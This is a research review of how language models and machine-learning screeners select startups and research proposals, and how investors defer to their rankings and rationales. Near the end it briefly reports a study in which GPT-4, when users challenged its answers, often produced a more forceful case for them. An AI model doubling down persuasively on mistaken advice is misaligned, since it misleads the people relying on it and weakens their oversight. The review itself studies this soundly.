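A precision of 22% would still be extraordinary for a venture fund, since each success is worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars. Chen and colleagues estimate that roughly 5,000 American startups a year raised more than $100,000. At the rates above, DeepSeek-V3 would choose about 13 of them and three would succeed, which could earn a small fund very good returns.

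There are good reasons to doubt that DeepSeek-V3 would do as well in a real market as it did in the test. The results for each part of the data imply that it picked only about 42 founders out of 9,000, of whom 24 were successes, so a handful of different answers would change its precision noticeably. The failures in the test may also be unusually clear ones. Under Chen and colleagues' definitions, a company that sold for $100 million is neither a success nor a failure, so the model may never have had to judge the middling companies that are common in a real market.

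DeepSeek-V3 achieved its precision by making very few picks, and it missed 97% of the successes. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 69% of them, but only 12.6% of its picks were right, not much better than the 9% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored best on a measure that combines precision with the share of successes found and gives precision more weight. By the calculation above, its precision would fall from 29.1% to about 7% in the real market, not far above the leading firms' 5.6%.

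Even this comparison isn't quite fair to either side. The model has the advantage of being able to pick anyone, while leading firms can invest only in companies that they hear about and that accept their money. But the model has only a career history to go on, and the firms can also meet the founders and look at the product. The scores date from September 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

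### Evidence from French tax records

*Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025) uses data on what became of companies that nobody backed, which investors almost never have. The French statistics office surveys people who have just started companies, and tax files show how those companies do later. Together, the surveys and tax files cover 121,936 companies that started in 1998, 2002, 2006 or 2010.

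Lyonnet and Stern used gradient boosting, not a language model. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in turn, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They trained the model on the first three groups to predict a company's revenue at age five from facts such as the founder's education, plans and industry. They then had it rank the 37,353 companies from 2010. Investors had backed 120 of these, so the researchers compared those companies with the model's top 120.

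The model's picks did much better. Their revenue at age five averaged 6.05 on a logarithmic scale, against 2.82 for the companies investors backed and 2.43 for all new companies. Failed companies count as having no revenue, so avoiding failures raises this average a lot. That could favour a model that picks safe, unexceptional businesses, but the model's top 120 also included more of the best performers.

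When Lyonnet and Stern trained a version of their model to predict exits, its picks had only as many exits as the investors' did. This result is the closest to what a fund is paid for, but it may understate the model's ability, because venture investors help their companies find buyers and the model's picks mostly had no such help. For the same reason, the researchers preferred revenue as their main target. A model trained on exits would tend to pick the kinds of company that investors already like.

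Investors may not have been able to back all the companies they missed. The data don't show which founders wanted venture money, and the owners of a profitable family business may not want to sell shares. Lyonnet and Stern therefore limited the model to companies in the same industries and places as the ones investors chose, and then to founders with similar growth plans or similar trouble finding finance. The model still had an advantage, but a smaller one.

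The researchers also estimated how much better choices might have raised the average multiple, the money returned for each euro invested. Picking the most promising companies in the same industries and places would have raised it by about 50%, and choosing freely among the top 1% of companies by predicted revenue would have raised it by nearly 200%. These estimates are rough because nobody negotiated a price for most of the companies, so the researchers inferred values from revenue and typical deals. They found that the model's advantage would disappear only if investors had to accept worse terms for its picks than in about 92% of French deals, or had got exceptionally good terms for the companies they chose themselves.

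The model predicted which of the companies that investors backed were likely to do badly. Dropping the half it ranked lowest would have raised the average multiple by an estimated 40%. This estimate doesn't depend on guessing which startups would have accepted an offer, because investors only had to turn down more of the companies they already had access to.

Lyonnet and Stern trace many of the mistakes to traits that investors overrate. Male founders were 1.4 times as likely to get venture money as the exit forecasts would justify, founders in Paris twice as likely, and graduates of France's elite schools three times as likely. These founders do succeed more often on average, but investors exaggerated the difference.

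Such errors are easy to make when success is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 600 of 10,000 founders went to elite schools, including 20 of the 100 most successful. An investor who looks at the winners sees a striking number of elite graduates, but only 20 of the 600 elite graduates, or 3.3%, became winners, and 80 of the 100 winners did not go to elite schools.

Look-ahead bias is a smaller problem here because the model's only input is a table of data, with no news. Lyonnet and Stern used facts that an investor could easily have learned at the start, and they tested the model on a later group of companies. However, the training data includes the five-year revenue of companies that started in 2006, which was known only in 2011, a year after the test companies started. This probably makes little difference, since the results hold up when they leave out a training group.

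The study is strong evidence that French investors chose poorly around 2010, but weaker evidence that a model should choose for them. The investors did not know their choices would be compared with a model's, and founders had no reason to tailor their answers to the model, as some will once they know which facts raise their score.

### What counts as a success

The tests define success differently, so a model that does well on one may do poorly on another. Csaszar and colleagues count money pledged before anyone knows whether the product works. VCBench counts a company as a success if investors put more than $500 million into it, even if it later collapses. Revenue at least shows that customers paid for something, but a company can have high revenue and lose money on every sale.

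In *Generative AI-powered venture screening*, Vismara, Latifi and colleagues tested a language-model system on 61,814 startups from the records of Freigeist Capital, a German venture firm where one of them works. They compared how the system and four of the firm's analysts sorted startups into groups of similar companies. They deliberately didn't measure whether the startups later succeeded, because venture money itself makes a company more likely to succeed.

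The system scored 0.35 and the analysts 0.37 on a measure that compares each startup's similarity to its own group with its similarity to other groups. The system scored 70% higher than the analysts on another measure, which compares the spread between groups with the spread inside them. Grouping startups well helps a firm that wants, say, every robotics startup in Germany on one list, but it doesn't show which of them to fund.

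Vismara and colleagues also report that the system worked 537 times as fast as an analyst. They assume an analyst spends two hours on each startup, which implies about 13 seconds for the system. But they cite older research in which experienced investors made many early rejections in under two minutes. The system would be about nine times as fast as an investor who takes two minutes. That would still be useful to a firm with 60,000 candidates, but speed has no bearing on look-ahead bias or accuracy because the system isn't forecasting anything.

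None of the venture tests measures whether a technology is useful to society, so in any of them a company that sells worthless dietary supplements could rank above one that is developing a badly needed antibiotic. Better forecasts would help investors find what will sell or attract more money, which is what most of them are paid to do. Such forecasts would not correct the gap between profit and social value that Acemoglu describes, and might widen it by moving money to the profitable option sooner.

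### Choosing between research proposals

Funders of research often have no sales or share price to predict, so they rely on expert judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models share that judgement in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher.

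To build the test, Baig and colleagues had a language model write research proposals. Researchers scored the proposals individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale, and the researchers were strongly confident in their scores. Look-ahead bias is hardly an issue, because the proposals were new and had no results that a model could have memorized.

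The 77% agreement was measured on pairs chosen because people agreed on them. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Funders also have to decide many closer cases, and nobody has shown that researchers would beat a model on those. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion.

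The models' scores are imprecise too, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points on 92 pairs, and almost all were close enough to 50% that the models could have been guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly they answered it, though a good proposal may change the question instead.

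Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol are among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance here. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with researchers.

Agreement with experts is also an imperfect standard, because experts may be wrong about which project would teach the field more. *TastyBench*, an early-stage research update, instead tested whether models could predict the rate at which other papers cite a piece of research. Leading models did poorly at this too, although its authors suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research.

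The contrast with Kickstarter may arise because the forecasts require different knowledge. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that their task suited language models because the result depended on how a large number of ordinary buyers would react, and models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want. The success of a research proposal depends more on whether an untried method will work, which is also what makes it hard to judge a company with a new technology and no customers.

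## Does screening by data favour technologies that resemble past ones?

A startup with a new technology has few precedents, so a model trained on past companies has little data for judging it. In *Data-driven Investors*, Bonelli (2023) studied what happened when venture firms adopted such models. In the February 2025 revision, adopters became better at screening startups that resemble earlier ones and shifted their investments towards them. They also became less likely to finance innovative startups that achieve rare major success.

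Bonelli's study is probably the most direct evidence that screening by data changes which technologies get money, because it examines real investments rather than a trial on old data. But other researchers have found that adopters search more widely, and Bonelli's causal argument depends on an event that changed venture capital in several ways at once.

### How Bonelli measures resemblance

The adopters are dozens of venture firms that built their own platforms to track and score startups. Firms rarely announce when they begin to rely on a model. Bonelli inferred adoption from job postings, according to Crumling's *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists* (2024). A firm that advertises for data specialists is probably building a system for them to work on. This method can miss firms that rent a vendor's scores, and it can't show how closely partners followed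 the model.

Bonelli then compared each firm's choices after it adopted a model with its earlier choices, when people did the screening. Lyonnet and Stern found that investors overrate founder traits common among past winners, so the earlier screening wasn't neutral either. Bonelli found that firms moved further towards familiar kinds of business after adopting a model.

To measure this, he calculated each startup's backward-similarity, which he explains in the HEC Paris interview *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*. He compared the text of a startup's business description with those of startups in the same industry that venture investors had funded earlier. A high score means that other companies have already tried something similar, while a low score suggests a new kind of product.

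One simple way to compare texts is to count the words they share. Suppose three delivery startups describe themselves as "app delivers groceries home", "app delivers meals home" and "underground tunnels carry parcels". The first two share three of their four words, so their similarity is 0.75. The third shares no words with either, so its similarity to both is zero. If investors had already funded the grocery app, the meal app would look more familiar than the tunnels.

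The measure depends on how companies describe themselves. A startup with a new battery chemistry may look ordinary if it calls its product "a cheaper battery for electric cars", while a conventional lender can look original by using fashionable words. A company that resembles earlier ones may also do more good than an original one. For example, a tenth company working on a malaria vaccine may be more useful than the first to deliver parcels by tunnel.

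Bonelli therefore also counted stock market listings and highly cited patents, outcomes that don't depend on wording. Adopters became less likely to fund startups that achieved either. They got better at finding startups that survived and raised another round, but only among those with familiar businesses.

### Why better forecasts can lead to more familiar choices

Screening by data can favour technologies that resemble past ones even if the model isn't biased against new ideas. In an earlier abstract, Bonelli argues that data technologies give investors an advantage in forecasting outcomes that occur often in historical data. Investors then have a reason to put more money into what they can forecast well.

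Suppose familiar startups return 2.0 times the money invested on average, and novel ones 2.2 times. An investor who can't tell good companies from bad in either group should choose the novel ones. The investor then gets a model that predicts which familiar startups will fail, and avoiding those raises the average return on the familiar group to 2.5 times. The model doesn't help the investor assess novel startups, but it gives the investor a good reason to ignore them. The investor also earns more, so a shift towards familiar startups isn't necessarily a mistake.

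Ranking can have the same effect. A model with little information about a company tends to give it a score near the average. If partners look only at the top 5% of scores, an average score leads to rejection as surely as a terrible one, and the firm can't later correct the mistake using its own data.

The choice of what to predict matters too. A company's probability of survival doesn't measure how large it could become. But survival and follow-on funding are common and show up within a few years, whereas major successes are rare and usually take much longer. Anyone who needs thousands of examples to train a model will be tempted to predict the common outcomes.

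### Fewer failures, lower returns

A venture firm can reduce its failures and still earn less. The table shows, with invented numbers, what happens to each dollar before and after a firm adopts a model.

| Outcome | Money returned per dollar | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | $0 | 60% | 45% |
| Modest success | $1.50 | 35% | 53% |
| Major success | $40 | 5% | 2% |
| **Average return per dollar** | | **about $2.50** | **about $1.60** |

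The average return before adoption is 0.35 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 40, or 2.525. Afterwards it is 0.53 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 40, or 1.595. The firm has a quarter fewer failures, but its average return has fallen by more than a third.

Turning a failure into a modest success gains $1.50 per dollar invested, while turning a major success into a modest one loses $38.50. In a hundred equal investments, 15 fewer failures therefore make up for the loss of only about 0.6 major successes, and this firm has lost three.

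The result depends on how large the major successes are. If they returned nine times the money instead of 40, the two portfolios would earn the same, and if they returned less than nine, the safer portfolio would earn more. A fund that buys into mature companies, where few investments return nine times the money, might do well with a model that mainly avoids failures. The same model could greatly reduce the returns of a fund that invests at the earliest stage.

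Partners might prefer the safer portfolio even when it earns less on average. A fund of 20 companies with independent outcomes has about a 36% chance of getting no major success before adoption and a 67% chance afterwards. But when a fund has no major success, it gets back only about 55 cents on the dollar before adoption, compared with 81 cents afterwards. The safer fund also has more surviving companies to show limited partners a few years in, when the firm wants to raise its next fund.

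The loss to society depends on what happens to the startups the firm no longer backs. This firm's portfolio loses three of every five major successes, but some of those companies would find money elsewhere. Bonelli's results show a change in what adopters fund, but they don't by themselves show how many breakthroughs got no funding at all.

Bissoto (2024), in *Venture Selection Via Machine Learning*, argues that reducing failures greatly increases returns. In his simple model, a company either succeeds or returns nothing. To gain 25% overall, a fund with a 7% success rate needs each success to return about 18 times the stake (1.25 / 0.07), while a fund with an 8% success rate needs about 16 times. Bissoto's own figures are much lower because he divides only the 25% gain by the success rate and leaves out the original stake, which the fund also has to recover.

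Bissoto's point holds with the corrected figures, but only because his model has two outcomes, so each failure avoided counts as another full success. The adopters in Bonelli's study both avoided failures and funded fewer major successes, which is impossible in Bissoto's model.

### What cloud computing changed

A change after adoption doesn't prove that the model caused it, because a firm might decide to make safer investments and hire data scientists as part of the same plan. Bonelli needed a reason for firms to automate that was unrelated to their taste in startups, so he used the launch of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business.

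The argument has four steps:

1. AWS let startups rent computing power in small amounts, which made software and web companies much cheaper to start.
2. Founders started more companies in those industries.
3. Investors in those industries had more candidates to evaluate but no more time, so they had a stronger reason than other investors to automate screening.
4. If these investors then moved towards familiar businesses, automation is a likely cause.

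The timing supports the argument, because Amazon had developed the technology for its own use and investors didn't anticipate that it would open it to outsiders in 2006. But the last step holds only if AWS affected these investors' choices through automation alone. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) shows that AWS also affected those choices directly.

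One study compared startups in the industries that benefited most from Amazon Web Services (AWS) with startups in other industries, before and after AWS launched. First funding rounds became about 20% smaller in the industries that benefited most. Startups that survived at least three years raised as much in total as before, so AWS mainly made it cheaper to find out whether an idea worked.

Cheaper tests can make it worthwhile to fund startups that will probably fail. Suppose a first round costs $5 million and has a 5% chance of revealing a company worth $90 million after later costs. The expected value is $4.5 million, less than the cost of the round, so the investor declines. If the round costs 20% less, or $4 million, the investor accepts, even though the startup is just as likely to fail.

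Investors responded with a strategy called "spray and pray". They nearly doubled the number of first investments per year in the affected industries, without a matching increase in follow-on investments. They became less likely to take a board seat and backed younger, less experienced founders. More of the startups failed, but those that raised a second round gained nearly 20% more value between rounds than comparable startups elsewhere. Ewens and colleagues see this as a sign that investors were funding more long shots, since a company with little potential wouldn't jump in value after one good result.

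AWS by itself led to more failures, but Bonelli's adopters got better at avoiding them. The direct effect of AWS therefore can't easily explain his finding on failures, and may even have hidden part of it.

The finding on major successes is less secure. An investor who backs many long shots for their very large potential payoffs may see a smaller share succeed, whether or not the investor uses a model. Patents raise a similar problem. Ewens and colleagues find that AWS reduced the relative share of innovation in complex technologies, where early tests cost more and reveal less. An investor who moved from medical devices to web startups because the startups had become cheap to test would probably end up with fewer highly cited patents, even if people did all the screening.

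Comparing investments within the same industry and year would remove much of this problem, but it wouldn't account for changes in how a particular firm works. Partners with twice as many new companies to handle have less time for each, and they may choose simpler businesses for that reason alone.

There is also evidence of a wider shift, though it may have had causes other than screening by data. Carniel, Gastaud and Dalle (2019), in *The temporal evolution of venture investment strategies in sector space*, mapped 110,000 funding rounds of 52,000 American startups from 2000 to 2017. Early-stage money moved towards lower-tech sectors and became more concentrated as accelerators emerged. These programmes give groups of young startups a little money and mentoring. Ewens and colleagues link the rise of accelerators to AWS too, because investors who spread their money over many startups had less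 time to advise each one.

Carniel and colleagues also found that startup funding had more recently begun to shift away from that low-tech pattern. Venture firms were hiring more data scientists during those years, so automation can't have been the main influence on the industry's overall mix of investments. But adopters were a small part of the industry, so automation could still have changed what they funded.

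### New places and new ideas

Crumling's results look at first like the opposite of Bonelli's. She followed 927 American venture firms from 2010 to 2022 and counted a firm as data-driven from the date it hired its first data specialist. She excluded specialists hired to help startups the firm had already backed. After that date, firms made 15% more investments a year outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the three states where most venture activity happens. In areas with fewer than 25 venture investments over the previous five years, the increase was 60%.

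The percentages are large partly because the starting numbers are small. The 15% amounts to about one extra investment per firm every two years, and the 60% to about one every six or seven years.

Firms also relied less on their usual contacts. When they invested in another state, they were 4% to 7% less likely to invest alongside a local investor. Firms that had specialised in one industry became about 40% more likely to invest in a different one.

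To check whether growing firms simply invest in more places, Crumling looked at firms that hired a venture partner instead of a data scientist. They also made more investments, but only in the usual hubs. Her results held up when she used firms' early exposure to AI and the timing of their fundraising to isolate adoption that had less to do with current demand for startups. This is reasonable evidence that data tools widened firms' search, though a firm might still have hired a data scientist because it had already decided to search more widely.

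The investments outside the hubs failed more often than the same firms' investments inside them, but also more often led to a stock market listing or a valuation of at least $1 billion. A later version of the research, which Crumling summarises for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, covers new industries as well as new places. In that version, data-driven firms make about 20% more investments outside their usual networks each year, without investing more overall. They are particularly likely to back first-time founders and people who didn't attend elite universities.

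In that version, the advantage in major successes appears among startups that survived their early funding rounds. These startups do better than both those that data-driven firms backed within their networks and those that other firms backed outside theirs. This comparison needs care because, if more startups fail early, the survivors are a more select group. Local activity grew by roughly 10% to 30% after a data-driven firm made its first investment in a neglected region, as other investors followed.

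A firm can invest in new places without investing in new ideas. Suppose a firm used to fund a startup in Boston with an untested battery technology, and now funds a meal-delivery app in Omaha. Its investments have become broader by Crumling's measure, because Omaha is outside the hubs, but narrower by Bonelli's, because many delivery apps came before. Moving into another industry is ambiguous in the same way. A software investor who backs a conventional restaurant chain has entered a new industry but hasn't funded a new idea.

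One screening system can search company registers and websites for startups that the partners would never have heard about, then use a scoring model that ranks those resembling past successes higher. Crumling makes a similar distinction between the two studies, describing hers as about the cost of searching and Bonelli's as about the ability to screen. Mazet Sonilhac found a comparable effect in French banking. Faster internet led banks to offer their usual loans to small businesses farther away, without a decline in loan quality.

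The findings on major successes are harder to reconcile, but they don't directly conflict. Crumling mainly compares different investments by data-driven firms, while Bonelli looks at how firms' chances of major success changed after they adopted the technology. In another invented example, a firm makes 70 investments in the hubs and 30 elsewhere, and 5% of each group become major successes, or five in total. After adopting a model, it makes 65 investments in the hubs, of which 2% become major successes, and 35 elsewhere, of which 6% do. Its expected total falls to 3.4, even though investments outside the hubs now succeed three times as often as those inside. Whether real firms follow this pattern is unknown, because nobody has scored Crumling's out-of-network startups for backward-similarity.

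### Models that look for big winners

Bissoto challenges Bonelli more directly, arguing that the tilt towards safe companies comes from how investors use the technology and not from its limits. He trained models on American funding rounds from a database covering 1995 to 2020. For the main results he dropped the last five years because many outcomes weren't yet known, which left 34,902 rounds.

The best-known result comes from random forests, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Used to predict which startups would eventually list on the stock market, the method directed 55% more money to companies that listed than an average investor would have, and about half as much to failures. In the early Series A and Series B funding rounds, its precision was nearly four times that of random selection. A model built to predict listings can therefore find more of them without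 selecting more failures, at least in past data.

But Bissoto's "average investor" is simulated by picking startups at random within each round, so the comparison doesn't show that the model would beat real partners. Lyonnet and Stern did compare their exit model with real investors, and its picks had only as many exits as the investors' picks. A listing also doesn't show that a company's technology is new. A model could find many future listings among conventional software companies and never pick an unfamiliar idea.

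Bissoto also looks at investments by Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which all released free machine-learning software in 2015 or 2016. Before 2016 they took part in about 1.2% of the funding rounds of startups that later went public, and afterwards in about 6.25%. They didn't move into new sectors, which Bissoto says is consistent with Bonelli, but many of their investments were outside software.

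This is weak evidence about screening by model. A company can release machine-learning software without its investment team using it to choose startups. The three companies also had a lot of money to invest and could offer startups customers, expertise and prestige, any of which might have got them into better deals.

An earlier study, *Data-Driven Venture Capital (DDVC)* (2021), matched the portfolios of data-driven firms with those of other firms and found that adopting data-driven methods tended to increase successful exits. How far this counts against Bonelli depends on what kind of exits they were. Bissoto points out that acquisitions are an ambiguous sign, because a buyer may want a thriving company or only the remains of a failed one. A firm's portfolio could easily include more acquisitions but fewer breakthroughs.

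People face a similar trade-off between familiar and novel companies. In *Human Capital Breadth and the Financing of Innovative Startups*, Duevski finds that venture partners with broader backgrounds are more likely to lead investments in startups with unexplored business models, and that these startups are more likely to achieve major success. The same partners do worse with familiar businesses. This suggests that firms using models could calculate each startup's backward-similarity, use the model to rank the familiar ones, and send those with few precedents straight to a partner with broad experience.

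### Do the results apply to language models?

Bonelli's paper dates from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The adopters he studied used predictive models trained on earlier startups. A large language model can also read about a new technology and relate it to what it has learned about physics or medicine, even if no similar startup has ever raised money. That could make it better than those earlier models at judging unfamiliar companies.

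The old pattern may still continue, because some developers use language models as one part of a conventional prediction system. In *A fused large language model for predicting startup success*, Maarouf, Feuerriegel and Pröllochs combine a startup's description of itself with facts such as its age, sector and number of founders. A system that learns from past outcomes like this has the same shortage of precedents, however well it processes text.

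The rules around a language model can also put new ideas at a disadvantage. DealsFlow caps market and traction scores that lack outside support, which is a sensible defence against exaggeration. But a company trying to create a market will often have no competitors, customers or industry reports for the software to find, so it may hit the cap because it is new.

Recent tests of language models don't establish whether screening with them favours technologies that resemble past ones. Vismara and colleagues come closest, because their system sorted startups into groups of similar companies about as well as analysts did. This makes resemblance easy to measure, but an investor could use the groups either to find more companies like past winners or to find companies that fit no group. VCBench provides the founder's career history but little about the business idea, so it can't show whether models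 undervalue new ideas. The Kickstarter tournament did include product descriptions, but it didn't measure how the models treated unusual products. A direct test would compare a language model's scores for novel and familiar startups that later did equally well, using companies whose outcomes couldn't have been in its training data.

Bonelli's study will be harder to repeat for investors who use language models. Bonelli and Crumling could identify adopters because firms had to recruit specialists to build a screening system. A partner can now paste a pitch deck into a chatbot and ask for a score without recruiting anyone, so researchers have no job advert to find.

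## Who really decides once a model has ranked the options?

People still vote on each investment at almost every venture firm, but they have little control if they know only what a model has passed on to them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's directors, but the directors may defer to top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

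### Why committees approve what they are shown

Aghion and Tirole model a boss and a subordinate who must choose between projects that look identical at first. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss finds out, she picks her favourite, whatever he suggests. If only he finds out, she approves his proposal, because a project she picked blindly would probably be worse. Her favourite is worth B to her, and his is worth a fraction α of that on average. Before the cost of investigating, she can expect

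E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

A venture firm's partners resemble the boss, and its screening model resembles the subordinate. Suppose the partners' own favourites are worth B, and the model's candidates are worth 80% as much. The partners have a 20% chance of knowing enough to choose for themselves, and the model finds a good candidate 90% of the time. The firm's expected value is then 0.776B. If the firm scans many more companies and the partners' chance of knowing enough falls to 5%, the expected value drops only to 0.734B. The partners now choose from their own knowledge a quarter as often, but the firm has lost about 5% of the value and saved them a lot of time.

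Partners also have less reason to check a better model. The benefit of being informed is proportional to 1 − αe, which is 0.28 in this example. If α and e both rise to 0.95, this factor falls to about 0.10. It is therefore sensible for partners to investigate less as the model improves, but they give up control when they do.

Overload and urgency have the same effect. Aghion and Tirole mention outside examiners who first see a thesis when it is finished and usually have to accept it. An investment committee that first hears of a company in a finished memo is in a similar position.

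The theory doesn't fit software perfectly. A human subordinate makes less effort if his boss often overrules him, which is one of the main reasons to give him formal authority. Overruling a model doesn't make it any worse, so a firm can leave the vote with its partners. Committees may therefore keep voting long after their votes have stopped making much difference.

A model also has no aims of its own, so its authority belongs partly to the people who chose its weights, its pass mark and the outcome it predicts. They may be the partners, the firm's data team or an outside vendor. Partners who set the pass mark themselves and understand what it excludes keep a good deal of control, even if they read only about the companies that pass.

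### How much of the narrowing does the model do?

Suppose a model shortlists 300 of 10,000 companies and partners fund ten of them. The model makes 9,700 of the 9,990 rejections, or 97%. The partners also cut severely, rejecting 290 of the 300 companies on the shortlist, even though their small share of total rejections makes them look almost irrelevant.

A fairer measure compares how many times each step shrinks the field. The model narrows it about 33-fold and the partners 30-fold, for a total of 1,000-fold. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, with 1.52 for the model and 1.48 for the partners out of a total of 3, so each does about half of the narrowing. If the model passed only 100 companies, it would do two thirds.

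But a filter changes the shortlist only where people would have chosen differently. If junior staff would have chosen the same 300 companies, the model only saved them work. If their choices were unrelated to the model's, the two lists would share only about nine companies, and the model would have changed nearly the whole shortlist. A firm can measure the model's effect only if people screen some of the same companies without seeing the scores.

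Older filters also excluded most candidates. Venture firms traditionally found companies through referrals, their own contacts and scouting, according to Hellmann and colleagues. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that firms consider an average of 101 opportunities for each deal they close. At that rate, a firm that makes ten investments would consider about 1,010 companies and never look at almost 9,000 of the 10,000 in the example. A founder who knew nobody at the firm could miss out without anyone deciding against her. The model at least applies a rule that someone can test, which is hard to do with a partner's personal contacts.

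### A field experiment on AI advice

Lane and colleagues tested how much a model's recommendations change people's choices. They worked with MIT Solve, a programme that funds and supports ventures tackling social problems, and randomly picked 48 of the 531 entries to its 2024 health equity challenge. The screeners were 72 experts, mostly programme reviewers and staff, and 156 students and recent graduates.

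Screeners judged each entry on five criteria. The organisers considered three objective, such as whether the venture had at least a prototype, and two subjective, such as whether the entry was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry.

The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, a bare recommendation, or a recommendation with a written rationale. Screeners could always read the full application, but they had a two-and-a-half-minute timer for each one. The table shows how often they agreed with the AI. For the "No AI" column, the researchers compared screeners' decisions with recommendations the screeners hadn't seen.

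| AI recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Reject | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |

The advice changed roughly 20 decisions in 100, because people would have agreed with most of the recommendations they followed even without seeing them. A firm that knew only that its staff agreed with a model 75% of the time, and not the 54% figure, might think the model controlled three quarters of their decisions.

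The effect was larger for rejections. On their own, people passed 62% of the entries that the AI would have rejected. When they saw the AI's rationale, they often deferred to the AI but still passed about 35%.

Part of the effect came from how the researchers set up the AI, which passed an entry only if its confidence score was at least 75% on every criterion. They chose that threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary, to match the organisers' aim of screening out more than half of the entries. The AI recommended rejecting 28 of the 48, and people who saw its advice were nine percentage points more likely to reject an entry than people who didn't. A lower threshold would probably have made the people who saw the advice more lenient, so whoever set it had some authority over the results without screening any entries.

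The written rationales made no significant difference when the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds. When the grounds were subjective, people followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. The effects were similar for experts and non-experts. Lane and colleagues point out that the model generates its rationale the same way it generates any other text, so a rationale can be plausible without showing how the model reached its recommendation.

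Deferring to the AI is sensible if its advice is good, and some of the advice in this study was good. In a later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), both groups with AI advice screened better than people without it. But the rationales made people more likely to follow the AI's advice without improving their decisions.

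*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on the newest version, which uses an independent expert panel's judgement as the standard. When shown rationales, people rejected more entries that the panel would have advanced, and they were less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. The panel's judgement is still an opinion, and it may be years before anyone knows which ventures work.

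The 2025 version also found some evidence that rationales lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential more often. If that holds in venture capital, it could add to the shift towards familiar businesses that Bonelli found. A model can easily produce a convincing argument against a product that has no customers yet.

The experiment probably understates the power of a screening model at a venture firm. All the participants opened the applications that the AI had marked for rejection, which let them overrule it. When a firm's software rejects companies automatically, nobody reads about most of them.

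### Why checking the advice is difficult

Camuffo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, randomly assigned 976 managers to work with an AI system designed for strategy, with the general chatbot GPT-4o, or without AI. Experienced managers produced better work without becoming overconfident. Highly educated managers became more confident, but their work didn't improve, so a venture firm can't assume that its best-educated partners will be the best at catching a model's mistakes. According to Csaszar and colleagues' summary of the research, the tool's design, as a structured "copilot" or a general chatbot, determines whether people evaluate its answers critically or passively hand over the task.

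Talking to colleagues may be a better check on a forecast than asking a chatbot. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and made less accurate forecasts than those who discussed the question with one another. The experiment covered only one stock, and it doesn't show whether ChatGPT made the forecasts worse or discussion improved them.

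People with AI advice also tend to answer when they should admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined to answer. They were right about a third as often as people without it, but nearly twice as confident. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones helped only partly. Because of how the questions were chosen, the experiments can't show whether AI advice helps or harms on average. They do suggest that a partner who has a confidently worded memo may be less likely to ask for another month of research.

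Some people prefer not to know why a model gave its advice. Alex Chan of Harvard Business School had participants act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans, using an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) reports that participants avoided looking at the AI's reasons when these caused them moral discomfort. A venture partner might similarly prefer not to learn that a founder scored badly because of where she lives.

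Even checking a model's answers may not be enough to correct them. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. When they questioned its answers, it often generated a more forceful case for them. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently, but a firm can't count on a model to correct its mistakes when someone challenges it.

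A subtler problem is that the person and the model may rely on the same evidence. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports on MIT research showing that a stronger AI can make joint decisions worse if people mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. Suppose a partner gives a startup a 10% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 9. Its pitch deck shows strong sales, which triples the odds and raises the chance to 25%. The model then gives the startup a high score because of the same sales. If the partner triples the odds again, she counts those sales twice and arrives at 50%.

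Alex Moehring, a researcher interviewed by MIT IDE, suggests training AI tools to focus on information that people aren't already using. In this example, the software could check whether the startup's customers exist and leave the partner to review the pitch deck.

Training may also help people resist persuasive but wrong explanations. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) covers a *Nature Medicine* study in which doctors did this much better than laypeople. Lane and colleagues found no such advantage for their experts. One possible reason is that doctors often learn fairly soon whether a diagnosis was right, while people who screen new ventures rarely do.

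### The pressure to remove people

If people defer to a model too much, a firm could encourage them to overrule it more often. But this makes decisions worse if the model is the better judge. In the Kickstarter tournament, combining the best investor's judgement with the best model's was less accurate than using the model alone.

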